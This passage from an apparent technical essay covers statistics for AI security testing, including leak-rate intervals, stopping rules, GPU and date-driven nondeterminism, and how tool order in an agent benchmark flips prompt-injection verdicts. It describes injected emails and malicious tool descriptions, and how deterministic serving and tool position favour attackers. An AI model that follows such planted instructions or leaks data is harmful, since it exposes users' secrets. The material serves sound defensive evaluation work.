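Ordinary error bars are least reliable on small test sets, where security testers most need them. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that such intervals are fine for benchmarks with thousands of examples but fail on small, specialised ones, and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points.

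The usual interval formula fails badly for the developer who saw no leaks in ten runs. The estimated rate and standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a method for evaluating AI coding tools, recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results, which is more reliable for rates near 0 and 1. The 3% to 19% given earlier for 4 leaks in 50 runs is a Wilson interval. The usual formula would have given 0.5% to 15.5%.

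When there are no leaks at all, a tester can calculate an upper bound directly. If each run leaks with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $N$ clean runs is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \dfrac{3}{N}$

If 300 runs produce no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 1%. With the developer's ten clean runs, the bound is 26%, so those runs were consistent with the laboratory's 8%. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million, which few laboratories could carry out if each run involves an agent working through several steps.

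At the 1% bound, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. Published attack rates can therefore depend heavily on how many attempts the testers allowed. The clean test of 300 runs is still useful because it rules out an assistant that leaks 8% of the time, but it can't show that the assistant is secure against someone who keeps trying.

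### When runs are not independent

All of these calculations require independent results, and results in AI tests can be dependent for many reasons. Suppose the laboratory's 300 emails are variations on 30 templates, and emails from the same template always succeed or fail together. The laboratory has then run only 30 independent tests, and its upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

The attacker's 63% chance can be wrong for the same reason. If one email in a hundred works every time and the rest never work, an attacker who picks one email and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of causing a leak, while an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance. The average leak rate is the same in both cases, which is one reason to publish results for each email.

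The serving system can also make runs depend on each other. If a provider stored a reply and returned it whenever the same request arrived, ten repeats would provide no more information than one. An update halfway through a test would make the early runs more like each other than like the later ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that either would invalidate their model and that they had no way to detect it. They had submitted everything in batches and didn't know the order in which the providers processed the requests. GPT-5.1 is a milder example. Its accuracy drifted over a week, so a hundred runs on Monday would be weak evidence of how it would perform on Thursday.

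Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent draws with fixed probabilities would, especially when the system acts as an agent. A model with a parameter for this extra variation fitted their data markedly better on both competition mathematics and a tool-use benchmark. As a basic check, a laboratory can repeat the whole test on several days and see whether the daily rates scatter more than the formula predicts. If they do, the scatter between days is a better basis for the error bar.

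### Hierarchical Bayesian analysis

A laboratory often has only a few runs of each attack, spread over several kinds of attack and several systems. Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution over the leak rates considered plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives a credible interval, which contains the true rate with a stated probability if the prior and the statistical model are right. A hierarchical model groups emails by kind of attack, and kinds of attack by system, so that each email's estimate also uses results from the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

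*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents software from the AI Security Institute for this kind of analysis. The paper uses the example of a 25% safety threshold on a dangerous task. Scores of 24.9% and 25.1% suggest almost the same risk, so a score alone is not enough to decide how to treat a system just below the threshold. A posterior lets the tester report the probability that the true rate exceeds 25%, which decision-makers can weigh against the consequences of being wrong.

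One of their examples also shows how easily a statistical method can change what is being measured. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding tasks and 84% on 6,768 reasoning tasks. An average over all the answers would be about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning tasks. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two categories, at about 65%, with a wide interval. This estimate is better seen as measuring a different quantity, one that gives coding and reasoning equal weight, although Luettgau and colleagues present it as a correction. A security laboratory should decide such weights before it chooses the software.

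Partial pooling needs particular care with attacks. Suppose attack emails cause a leak in 8% of runs on average, and one new email works in 5 runs out of 10. If the other emails had similar rates, the statistical model might give their shared average as much weight as 25 runs. The estimate for the new email would be $(2+5)/(25+10)$, or 20%, far below the 50% observed. That is reasonable if the new email's high success rate was probably luck. If emails tend to work either almost always or almost never, the shared average should get much less weight. If it counted as one run, the estimate would be about 46%.

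Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, where models usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt. They used a distribution that allows each task its own success rate and can put most of its weight near 0 and 1. A tester who kept the simpler model could underestimate the success rate of the one email that an attacker would choose.

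*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports the hierarchical approach. It compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates and could make AI models appear to differ when they didn't. Resampling whole groups helped, but its estimates shifted as the amount of data changed. The hierarchical models were the most stable on the agent benchmark.

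*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a package that reports conventional confidence intervals, which require no prior, although the paper acknowledges that Bayesian methods are more principled for small samples. In a dispute between a laboratory and a developer, the losing side can challenge the choice of prior. HiBayES users can answer that the prior is written down, so the other side can substitute its own and check whether the conclusion changes. The two approaches will usually agree when there are several hundred independent results, but with only ten, a careful report would show how much the answer depends on the prior.

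### When to stop

Repeating every case a fixed number of times is simple but can require a very large number of requests. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each, run five times, or a million requests for a single model. The paper introduces optstop, a tool from the AI Security Institute that checks during a test whether further runs are worthwhile. It stops sampling when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width or has nearly stopped shrinking. It applies these rules to both single items and whole groups of items.

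Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, most with 2,000 planned runs. All the runs were completed, and the software recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores would have changed by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

Stopping early is most dangerous when a behaviour is rare. The default target in these trials was a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. In a simplified calculation that starts with all leak rates equally likely, about 68 clean runs are enough to meet it. An assistant that leaks 1% of the time has about an even chance of producing no leaks in 68 runs. For estimated rates below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. This raises the requirement in the simplified calculation to about 350 clean runs and reduces the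 chance of missing a 1% leak rate to 3%.

None of the nine settings tested this safeguard, because even the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately. A simulation also found that intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time when items varied moderately. This matters more to a security tester than the savings do, because a narrow interval that misses the true value is more misleading than a wide one. The method also requires results that don't depend on their order, so testers should shuffle the cases. The institute's own test software doesn't do this by default. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which describes the tool, suggests trying it first on finished evaluations, then alongside a full run, and only then letting it stop a live test. A laboratory testing for rare leaks would benefit from staying at the second stage for some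 time.

Security testers often follow a cruder rule and stop at the first success. This is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but it inflates the estimated success rate. Suppose an email works 8% of the time, and many testers each try it until it works, then report one success divided by their number of attempts. Their reported rates will average about 22%, because testers who succeed on the first try report 100%, while no tester can report a rate more than 8 percentage points too low. A report should therefore give the stopping rule along with the counts. Ortin's procedure avoids the problem by fixing a minimum number of runs, a target width for the interval and a budget in advance.

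### Whether an average measures anything

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that averages such as the leak rate, however precise, don't measure the properties people care about. Those properties are dispositions. They describe what a system would do under various conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an engineer measures its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. Capabilities are dispositions that vary with the difficulty of a task. Propensities, such as a tendency to give away secrets, vary with incentives, including how urgent or legitimate a request appears.

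They compare benchmark scoring to taking the temperature of a cup of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips in eight indicators (several marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands) and notes which ones react. Five do, so the tea has "a temperature of 62.5%". The number rises with the heat of the tea, but it also depends on which indicators were chosen, so it doesn't measure how hot the tea is.

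They also find red-team attacks inadequate, because testers sample only a few conditions that they happened to think of. They reject statistical models that infer difficulty from performance alone as well. Under these models, a question counts as difficult because systems fail it, which doesn't explain why they fail. The same objection applies to the mixed models in NIST AI 800-3, at least when an evaluator reads their ability estimates as measurements of a capability. NIST found that the mixed models' difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, which suggests that nobody yet has a good theory of what makes a question hard for a language model.

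Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps. The tester defines the system, proposes which conditions cause the behaviour, finds a way to measure those conditions without looking at the system's results, and varies them to see how the probability of the behaviour changes. The result is a function, $p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$, that gives the probability of behaviour $v$ under conditions $\pi$ for a system with properties $\theta$.

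To apply the method to the email assistant, the laboratory might start by guessing that the sender's apparent authority affects the leak rate. It writes emails with the same hidden request from a stranger, from a colleague and from the company's IT department. Suppose the leak rates are 1%, 8% and 30%. A test with equal numbers of each would give an average of 13%, while a second laboratory that made half of its emails come from IT and split the rest equally would get about 17%. Both averages are correct, but the buyer could not learn from either one that the assistant leaks most often when a message appears to come from IT.

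A rate measured under declared conditions is still useful. Someone who works at 20 °C can use a steel rod's length at that temperature without knowing how the rod expands. Similarly, a developer can test an assistant on the same emails before and after a repair, and a buyer can compare two assistants on the same set. Voudouris and colleagues concede that scores are useful for narrow engineering purposes. Some of their complaints, such as the one about scores that don't specify which system they describe, are reasons to write a better specification rather than objections to averages themselves.

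The critique is strongest when someone uses the rate to predict behaviour under conditions the laboratory didn't test. This happens constantly in security, because attackers choose the conditions and have good reason to look for those where the rate is highest. A laboratory can't test every condition, and there is no mature theory of which ones matter, but it can publish separate rates for the few it suspects matter, such as the apparent sender. A company that receives mostly external mail can then reweight the results, and an evaluator interested in the worst case can start from the 30%.

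## Experiments on the same model with the same input

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely token. These differences start as rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and on how busy the server is. The statistics therefore have to allow for run-to-run variation at this setting too.

### Rounding and the order of addition

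Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and then 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

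*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a sum in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order gives about 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format whose rounding steps are about 65,000 times finer, both orders give about 1.0043.

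The scores $z_i$ from which a model picks its next token come from a very large number of such additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a short program that adds just eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

### From server load to a different answer

Most large models run on GPUs, chips that speed up a calculation by dividing it among many processors. Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication, a model's main operation, 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests also produces the same output. A common explanation for varying output was that the processors finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results in that order. Thinking Machines found that this does not happen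 when a language model generates text.

But a user controls only one request in that set. The other requests can change the user's answer in five steps:

1. The server processes requests from several users together, in a batch, because this is faster. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The software divides up the additions in a way that suits the batch. In a large batch, each processor can work through whole sums. In a small one, some processors would be idle, so the software may split a single sum between several processors and combine their subtotals.
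3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding and so the scores.
4. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the change can put the other one ahead.
5. Every later token then depends on the changed text.

Software is batch-invariant if a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests the server processes with it. Without batch invariance, the email assistant could reply differently to the same request at noon and at midnight. Processing requests together doesn't pass text between users, so it doesn't explain how one user might see another's data.

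The fourth step requires two tokens to be nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% under one set-up, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% under another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used the gap between the two highest scores for 2.6 million tokens to measure how common near ties are. The gap was under 0.1 for about 1% of the tokens, which means the leading token was at most 11% more likely than the runner-up. Moving a model from one type of GPU to another in BF16 typically shifted the gap by 0.063.

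These figures give a rough estimate of how often an answer will change. For small gaps, the share of tokens with a gap below $x$ was about $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift is equally likely to widen the gap or narrow it, so the chance that it changes a given token is about half the share of tokens with gaps smaller than the shift. With $\rho = 0.1$,

$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.063 \approx 0.003$

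The chance that at least one token changes in a reply of $L$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^L$, or about 61% for 300 tokens and almost 100% for 3,000. Using a fuller version of this calculation, Cooper and colleagues typically predicted about 1.5 times the rate they measured.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines tested the effect on Qwen3-235B, an openly available model from Alibaba. They asked it to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

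Queens is part of New York City, so both versions would probably have passed a test on Feynman's birthplace. The experiment is strong evidence against expecting identical output, but the researchers didn't score the answers, so it reveals little about how often a verdict would change.

They then replaced the parts of the software whose order of addition depended on the batch. The new versions always split a sum in the same way, even when another way would be faster. All 1,000 answers were then identical.

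The researchers measured how much batch invariance slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 requests for answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, and the first batch-invariant version took 55. Improving one component cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard software. They had made little effort to optimise it, so it could probably be made faster.

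### Different hardware and higher precision

Two laboratories that download the same model may run it on different chips. Yuan and colleagues ran four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at temperature zero on 12 set-ups. The set-ups combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32 requests). They reported that accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

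Both figures come from small reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The 9% is the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups, so the best and worst set-ups must have differed by at least 17 percentage points. The benchmark, a mathematics competition called AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so each one changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger mathematics benchmark, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The figure for answer length is also a standard deviation, averaged over questions. Models that answered without long working varied much less on AIME'24, by about 2 points in accuracy and 100 to 200 tokens in length.

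Higher precision removed most of this variation. With BF16, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers on MATH500 differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% with FP32. Its accuracy on AIME'24 was the same on all 12 set-ups with FP32. However, FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

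Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with three types of GPU, three models and four benchmarks. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPU types. On a single GPU, differences in how requests were batched made up to 25% of paired runs differ. LayerCast reduced the differences between GPU types to at most 0.51% of problems.

Higher precision couldn't reliably eliminate changed tokens because the chips still added numbers in different orders. Near ties between tokens become rarer only in proportion to the size of the gap, so ten times the precision means about a tenth as many changed tokens, and some always remain. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of addition in the model's matrix multiplications. All three GPU types then produced identical text in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth,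 the output for one problem still differed by a token because of a component they hadn't fixed, but the final answer stayed the same.

It is less clear whether hardware also changes success rates when the temperature is above zero. Yuan and colleagues ran each AIME'24 question 16 times at temperature 0.7. For the reasoning model with the 9% figure, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups in BF16. With 64 runs per question, this fell to 0.4 points. They attribute the variation largely to limited precision, but ordinary sampling could produce about as much. If the mean within-case variance is 0.10, as in the earlier email example, 30 questions with 16 runs each have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.10/480}$, or 1.4 points, and 64 runs each bring it to 0.7. Rounding may have undone the effect of fixing the random seeds, so that each set-up drew a new sample from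 much the same distribution.

### How far the probabilities move

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities instead of the finished text. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other, randomly chosen prompts, using four models, three Nvidia GPUs and one Huawei chip. About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%.

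The large changes occurred where a token's probability was between about 0.1 and 0.9. The formula for turning scores into probabilities explains this. When there are only two candidate tokens, a small shift $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability $p$ by about

$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the two tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. The scores themselves shifted by similar amounts in both cases.

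The variation was also similar across models and chips, and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that if one model's answers are more stable than another's, this is probably because it faces fewer close choices or writes shorter answers. They found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, so there's no generally safe batch size to recommend.

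Rounding on a different GPU might narrow the email assistant's gap between refusing and complying by 0.063. By the formula, an 8% chance of complying at temperature 1 would then become about 8.5%, a difference that would take tens of thousands of runs to detect. At temperature zero, the assistant would refuse with or without this change.

Suppose another email gives the assistant a 50.5% chance of refusing and a 49.5% chance of complying. At temperature 1, the same shift raises the leak rate from 49.5% to about 51%. At temperature zero, the assistant goes from always refusing this email to always complying. People often choose temperature zero to make results reproducible, but when the two probabilities are nearly equal, it makes the outcome much more sensitive to rounding.

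Fu and colleagues expect rounding to affect sampled text too. Rounding can certainly change which text a particular seed produces, but that doesn't mean it changes the overall leak rate, and they didn't measure rates of finished answers. They also suggest that a tester might predict how sensitive a prompt is from the token probabilities in a single run. This would avoid many repeat runs, and the fairly accurate predictions by Cooper and colleagues are some evidence that it could work.

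### A date the tester cannot see

Two requests can look identical to a tester and still differ when they reach the model. One cause is a date in the system prompt, like the one that made GPT-5.1's scores change. The standard templates for Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, which format messages for the model, add the date automatically. Qwen3's template doesn't, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Qwen3 could still give the date when they used it through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. They had left the system prompt empty and given the model no internet access.

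Researchers ran nine open models with every date in 2024 and kept everything else fixed. Scores on a model's best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on programming and 14 on mathematics problems that required written working. Longer answers contain more tokens that the date could change. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step on multiple-choice questions made its accuracy more sensitive to the date, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

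These gaps are between the best and worst of 366 results, so they are larger than the typical difference between two dates. For Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge benchmark, the gap was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates was about 0.5 points. This standard deviation was slightly larger than the variation from batch size, precision or GPU type, and equal to the variation from rewording the system prompt. The comparison covers one model and one benchmark, so the ranking may not hold for others.

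A changing date can also look like a hardware problem. Cooper and colleagues found that when their tests of Llama 3.2 ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different text on different GPUs. The differences disappeared when they fixed the date. A laboratory that blamed its GPUs might have spent money on higher precision, which wouldn't have helped.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise testers to remove the date from the template where they can, which is reasonable for a benchmark. Testers checking the security of the email assistant would do better to keep the date if the live system uses one, and to repeat the test with several dates. In a preliminary experiment, changing the user's location in the system prompt had a similar effect, so the date may not be the only hidden detail that matters.

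### What a tester can fix

A laboratory with its own copy of a model can now hold most of these conditions constant. vLLM, a widely used open-source program that serves models, has a single setting that turns on batch-invariant processing, described in its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. The instructions once required an Nvidia H100 or newer chip, but the feature now also works on older Nvidia chips, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel hardware. The developers have checked it on several dozen models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS.

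Batch invariance is still in beta, may slow the system down, and doesn't support every arrangement of a model across several GPUs. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a personal blog post by monishver11, describes a test that should have produced the same text with and without a technique for speeding up generation. The test failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 chips even with batch invariance turned on. A laboratory should check that the setting works, for example by sending the same request many times while varying the other traffic.

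Batch invariance also doesn't guarantee the same output on different hardware or software versions. Two laboratories that need identical text should use the same type of GPU and the same software, or something like the fixed order of addition that Cooper and colleagues developed. They also need the same date in the prompt.

An outsider testing a hosted service controls much less. They can fix their own messages and, where the service allows it, the temperature and seed. They generally can't choose the GPU, numerical precision or batch, or see everything in the system prompt. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI offers a seed setting and a "fingerprint" that helps users notice changes to the system behind a model, but promises only that output will be mostly consistent.

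An outside tester can still look for drift by repeating a few fixed control prompts throughout the test. If the control answers change more at busy times or on a new date, the tester has reason to suspect the serving conditions. This check can't identify the cause, but it takes little extra work, and a provider with access to the server's records could investigate further.

### The dispute over deterministic output

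Thinking Machines treats varying output as a bug engineers should fix. If the same request always gives the same answer, a developer can replay a failure and change one part of the system at a time to find the cause. Cooper and colleagues add that companies in finance, healthcare and law may have to reproduce a model's exact response for an audit.

Exact replay could also have helped determine whether the disputed Gemini notebook was another user's data or a hallucination. If Google's service had been deterministic and had logged the request and seed, Google could have run the request again. A hallucination would have reappeared word for word, so if the notebook had not reappeared, that would have been evidence that it came from outside the model.

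Joshi and colleagues oppose making deterministic output the default. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over possible answers, and that a single fixed answer hides the rest of it. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer at a higher temperature, but the answer at temperature zero is safe. A tester who uses temperature zero will find no risk, however often they repeat the test. A user who draws 16 answers at the higher temperature has about a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Joshi and colleagues accept that determinism is useful for debugging and for checking whether an update has broken something.

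The calculation is correct, but the paper offers weak evidence of how large the problem is in practice. In one table, Llama 3.1 8B produces harmful answers to 6% of attack prompts at temperature zero and to 32% when the attacker gets eight samples. According to its caption, the table shows results from simulations, which illustrate the argument but don't test it.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. One request for harmful instructions led to 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 cases of full compliance, so any single answer would have given a poor idea of the risk.

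In Larsen's results, the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, so they don't show that sampling makes models less safe on average. He suspects, though, that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to count. The instability was concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright-related requests fell below 80% agreement on a label, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

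Much of the dispute comes from confusing deterministic output with temperature zero. The examples in vLLM's documentation use a temperature of 0.7, a fixed seed and batch invariance, so the software samples its answers but can repeat each one exactly. A laboratory could run the malicious email with 1,000 different seeds to measure the leak rate, then replay any run that leaked so that an engineer can trace the failure.

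The value of determinism depends on the grade of reproducibility a test needs. It is essential for identical output, and is now largely achievable on one fixed set-up. It is more useful for finding the cause of a leak than for checking a repair. If the developer adds a sentence to the assistant's instructions and replays the seed that leaked, the new sentence changes the scores for every later token, so the replay is in effect a new draw. If the assistant originally leaked in 8% of runs, a useless repair would still appear to work about 92% of the time. To check the repair, the developer needs to compare leak rates before and after it over many seeds.

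Making the tested system deterministic helps produce identical verdicts, but the judge can still vary. Larsen found that at temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of requests still received different labels across five runs. For one model, the judge alone caused the changes in at least 9 of the 81 requests whose labels changed. Batch invariance in the tested system wouldn't remove those changes, so the laboratory would also have to make the judge's output reproducible, or do without a judge, as it can with the planted key.

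A fixed verdict can also be unrepresentative. One run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label from repeated runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one run per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is sensible for finding a model's usual response, but an attacker who can keep trying is looking for an unusual one. Three runs would miss a leak that occurs in 8% of runs about 78% of the time.

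Temperature zero can be misleading for the same-rate grade. In a fully deterministic system, 300 clean repeats of one email are no better evidence than one. In a system without batch invariance, the repeats can differ, but their frequencies depend on the server's traffic. A busier server might produce a different share of "New York City" answers, so the eight in 1,000 don't show that the model has a stable 0.8% chance of giving that answer. To estimate a rate that another laboratory can reproduce, the tester should sample at the temperature used in the live system, with a different recorded seed for each run.

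Critics have a stronger case against deterministic output in live services. Joshi and colleagues point out that it makes an attack reliable once someone has found it. An attacker would gain nothing by resending an email that failed, but could change a few words and try again, since even a different date can alter an answer. Once a version worked, it would work every time on that set-up, including against other companies whose assistants had the same instructions and files. A provider could avoid this by using a new random seed for each request, and log the seed so that it could still replay a reported leak.

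## Experiments on the test set-up

A laboratory can make every rerun of a test identical and still report a verdict caused by its own test software. This software, called the harness, sets the order in which an agent sees its tools, how long the agent can work and how a crash affects the score. Rerunning the test repeats these choices, so it can't show how they affected the verdict.

### One attack, two verdicts

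*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) found this problem in Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated attacks on AI agents. In each of the 400 cases used, an agent, such as a financial analyst or a medical adviser, receives a task, two harmless tools and an attacker's tool whose description contains a malicious instruction. If the agent calls the attacker's tool, the tool returns a text that the scorer checks for, and the attack counts as a success.

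The experiments used seven openly available models at temperature zero, with the server handling one request at a time to avoid batch effects. When a run was repeated exactly, every verdict stayed the same.

In one case, the agent acts as a psychological counsellor and the attacker's tool is called DiagnosisManipulation. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack failed in one run and succeeded in another, although the task, tools, malicious instruction, model and server were the same. The runs differed only in Python's hash seed, which affects how Python arranges some collections in memory and is separate from the random seed that controls sampling.

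The benchmark puts the tool names in a Python set, which has no defined order, and then turns the set into a list for the agent. Python picks a new hash seed each time the program starts, unless the user fixes one. The seed therefore determined whether the attacker's tool came first or last in the list.

Between these two seeds, 59 of the 400 verdicts changed. Across all pairs of seeds, Llama-3.1-8B changed 14.2% of its verdicts on average and 17.0% at most, while the other six models averaged between 2.3% and 9.5%. The attack success rate changed by at most 5 percentage points for any model, because attacks that started to succeed largely offset attacks that started to fail. Gemma-3-27B had the same success rate, 8.2%, with two seeds whose verdicts differed in 7.0% of cases. Of the roughly 33 attacks that succeeded with one seed, 14 failed with the other, and 14 different attacks succeeded.

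There is strong evidence that tool order caused the verdicts to change. The verdict never changed in the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to give a case the same tool order, but it changed in 1,313 of the 15,331 comparisons where the order differed. As a control, the researchers ran another benchmark, InjecAgent, which lists its tools in a fixed order. Changing the hash seed changed none of the 397 verdicts.

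A shift of 5 points is large compared with many published results. The original Agent Security Bench paper reported 39 defence effects, each as a single value, and 32 were no larger than 5 points. That paper tested different models, so some of the effects may well be real, but a reader can't tell which.

### Sorting the tools

Sorting the tool list alphabetically makes the runs agree, but it also favours the attacker. The benchmark's attacker tools all have names that begin with a capital letter, its harmless tools have lower-case names, and computers normally sort capitals first. Sorting therefore always puts the attacker's tool at the top of the list, where some models are more likely to choose it.

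Of the 400 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, 193 (48.2%) succeeded with the sorted list and 118 (29.5%) with the list in reverse order. Two other models became 6.5 and 6.6 percentage points more vulnerable when Bounite and Iklassov sorted the list, and the remaining four changed by 2.5 points or less. The order also affects comparisons between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart in reverse order and 12.6 points apart in sorted order.

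The right figure depends on the claim. If attackers can choose where their tool appears, the relevant figure is 48.2%. If the position is arbitrary, the average over random orders, which was 38.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, is a better estimate. A tester who reports any of these figures without giving the order leaves part of the measurand undefined.

### Influence and the sensitivity bound

Bounite and Iklassov use the term "content-free state" for conditions that a claim doesn't mention and that carry no information about the agent, attack or defence. Their framework, TARE (Testing Attribution of Reported Effects), attributes a result to the system only if it is larger than anything the measured state could have produced.

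The framework starts with influence, the share of verdicts that change when the state changes. Let $y_A(c,n)$ be 1 if the attack in case $c$ succeeds against system $A$ in state $n$, and 0 if it fails. For $N$ cases, the influence of changing the state from $n$ to $n'$ is

$I_A(n,n') = \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_c \left|\,y_A(c,n)-y_A(c,n')\,\right|$

The sum counts the changed verdicts. For the two Llama runs, the influence is 59/400, or 14.75%. The tester also measures the floor, which is the influence between two runs in the same state. On a server whose output varies, the floor is above zero, and only an influence above the floor is evidence that the state affects the verdicts.

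Influence limits how far an attack success rate can move:

$\left|\mathrm{ASR}_A(n)-\mathrm{ASR}_A(n')\right| = \left|\dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_c \big(y_A(c,n)-y_A(c,n')\big)\right| \le I_A(n,n')$

The inequality holds because each changed verdict moves the rate up or down by $1/N$, and changes in opposite directions cancel. The rate moves by the full influence only if all the changes go the same way.

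Now suppose $A$ is an agent with a defence and $B$ is the same agent without it. The measured effect of the defence is $\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_A - \mathrm{ASR}_B$. If the states of the two runs change, the effect can move by at most the sum of what the two rates can move:

$\left|\Delta(n_A,n_B)-\Delta(n'_A,n'_B)\right| \le I_A(n_A,n'_A)+I_B(n_B,n'_B)$

This is the sensitivity bound. An effect larger than its right-hand side keeps its sign under any state that changes no more verdicts than the measured states did.

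The researchers applied TARE to the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points with one hash seed and by 1.8 with another. Changing the seed altered 59 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, so the two estimates could differ by at most $(59+44)/400$, or 25.8 points. They differ by only 11 cases because most of the 103 changes cancelled out, but TARE still uses the full 25.8 points as its margin and requires both measured effects to exceed it. Neither does, so TARE classifies the effect as "not attributable at this margin", which doesn't mean that the defence has no effect.

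The researchers tested three defences on six models, and the effects passed in five of the 18 combinations. A warning wrapped around the task lowered the attack success rate for three models. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, the rate fell by 26.2 and 25.1 points, against a margin of 6.2. Markers placed around the task lowered the rate for one model and raised it for another.

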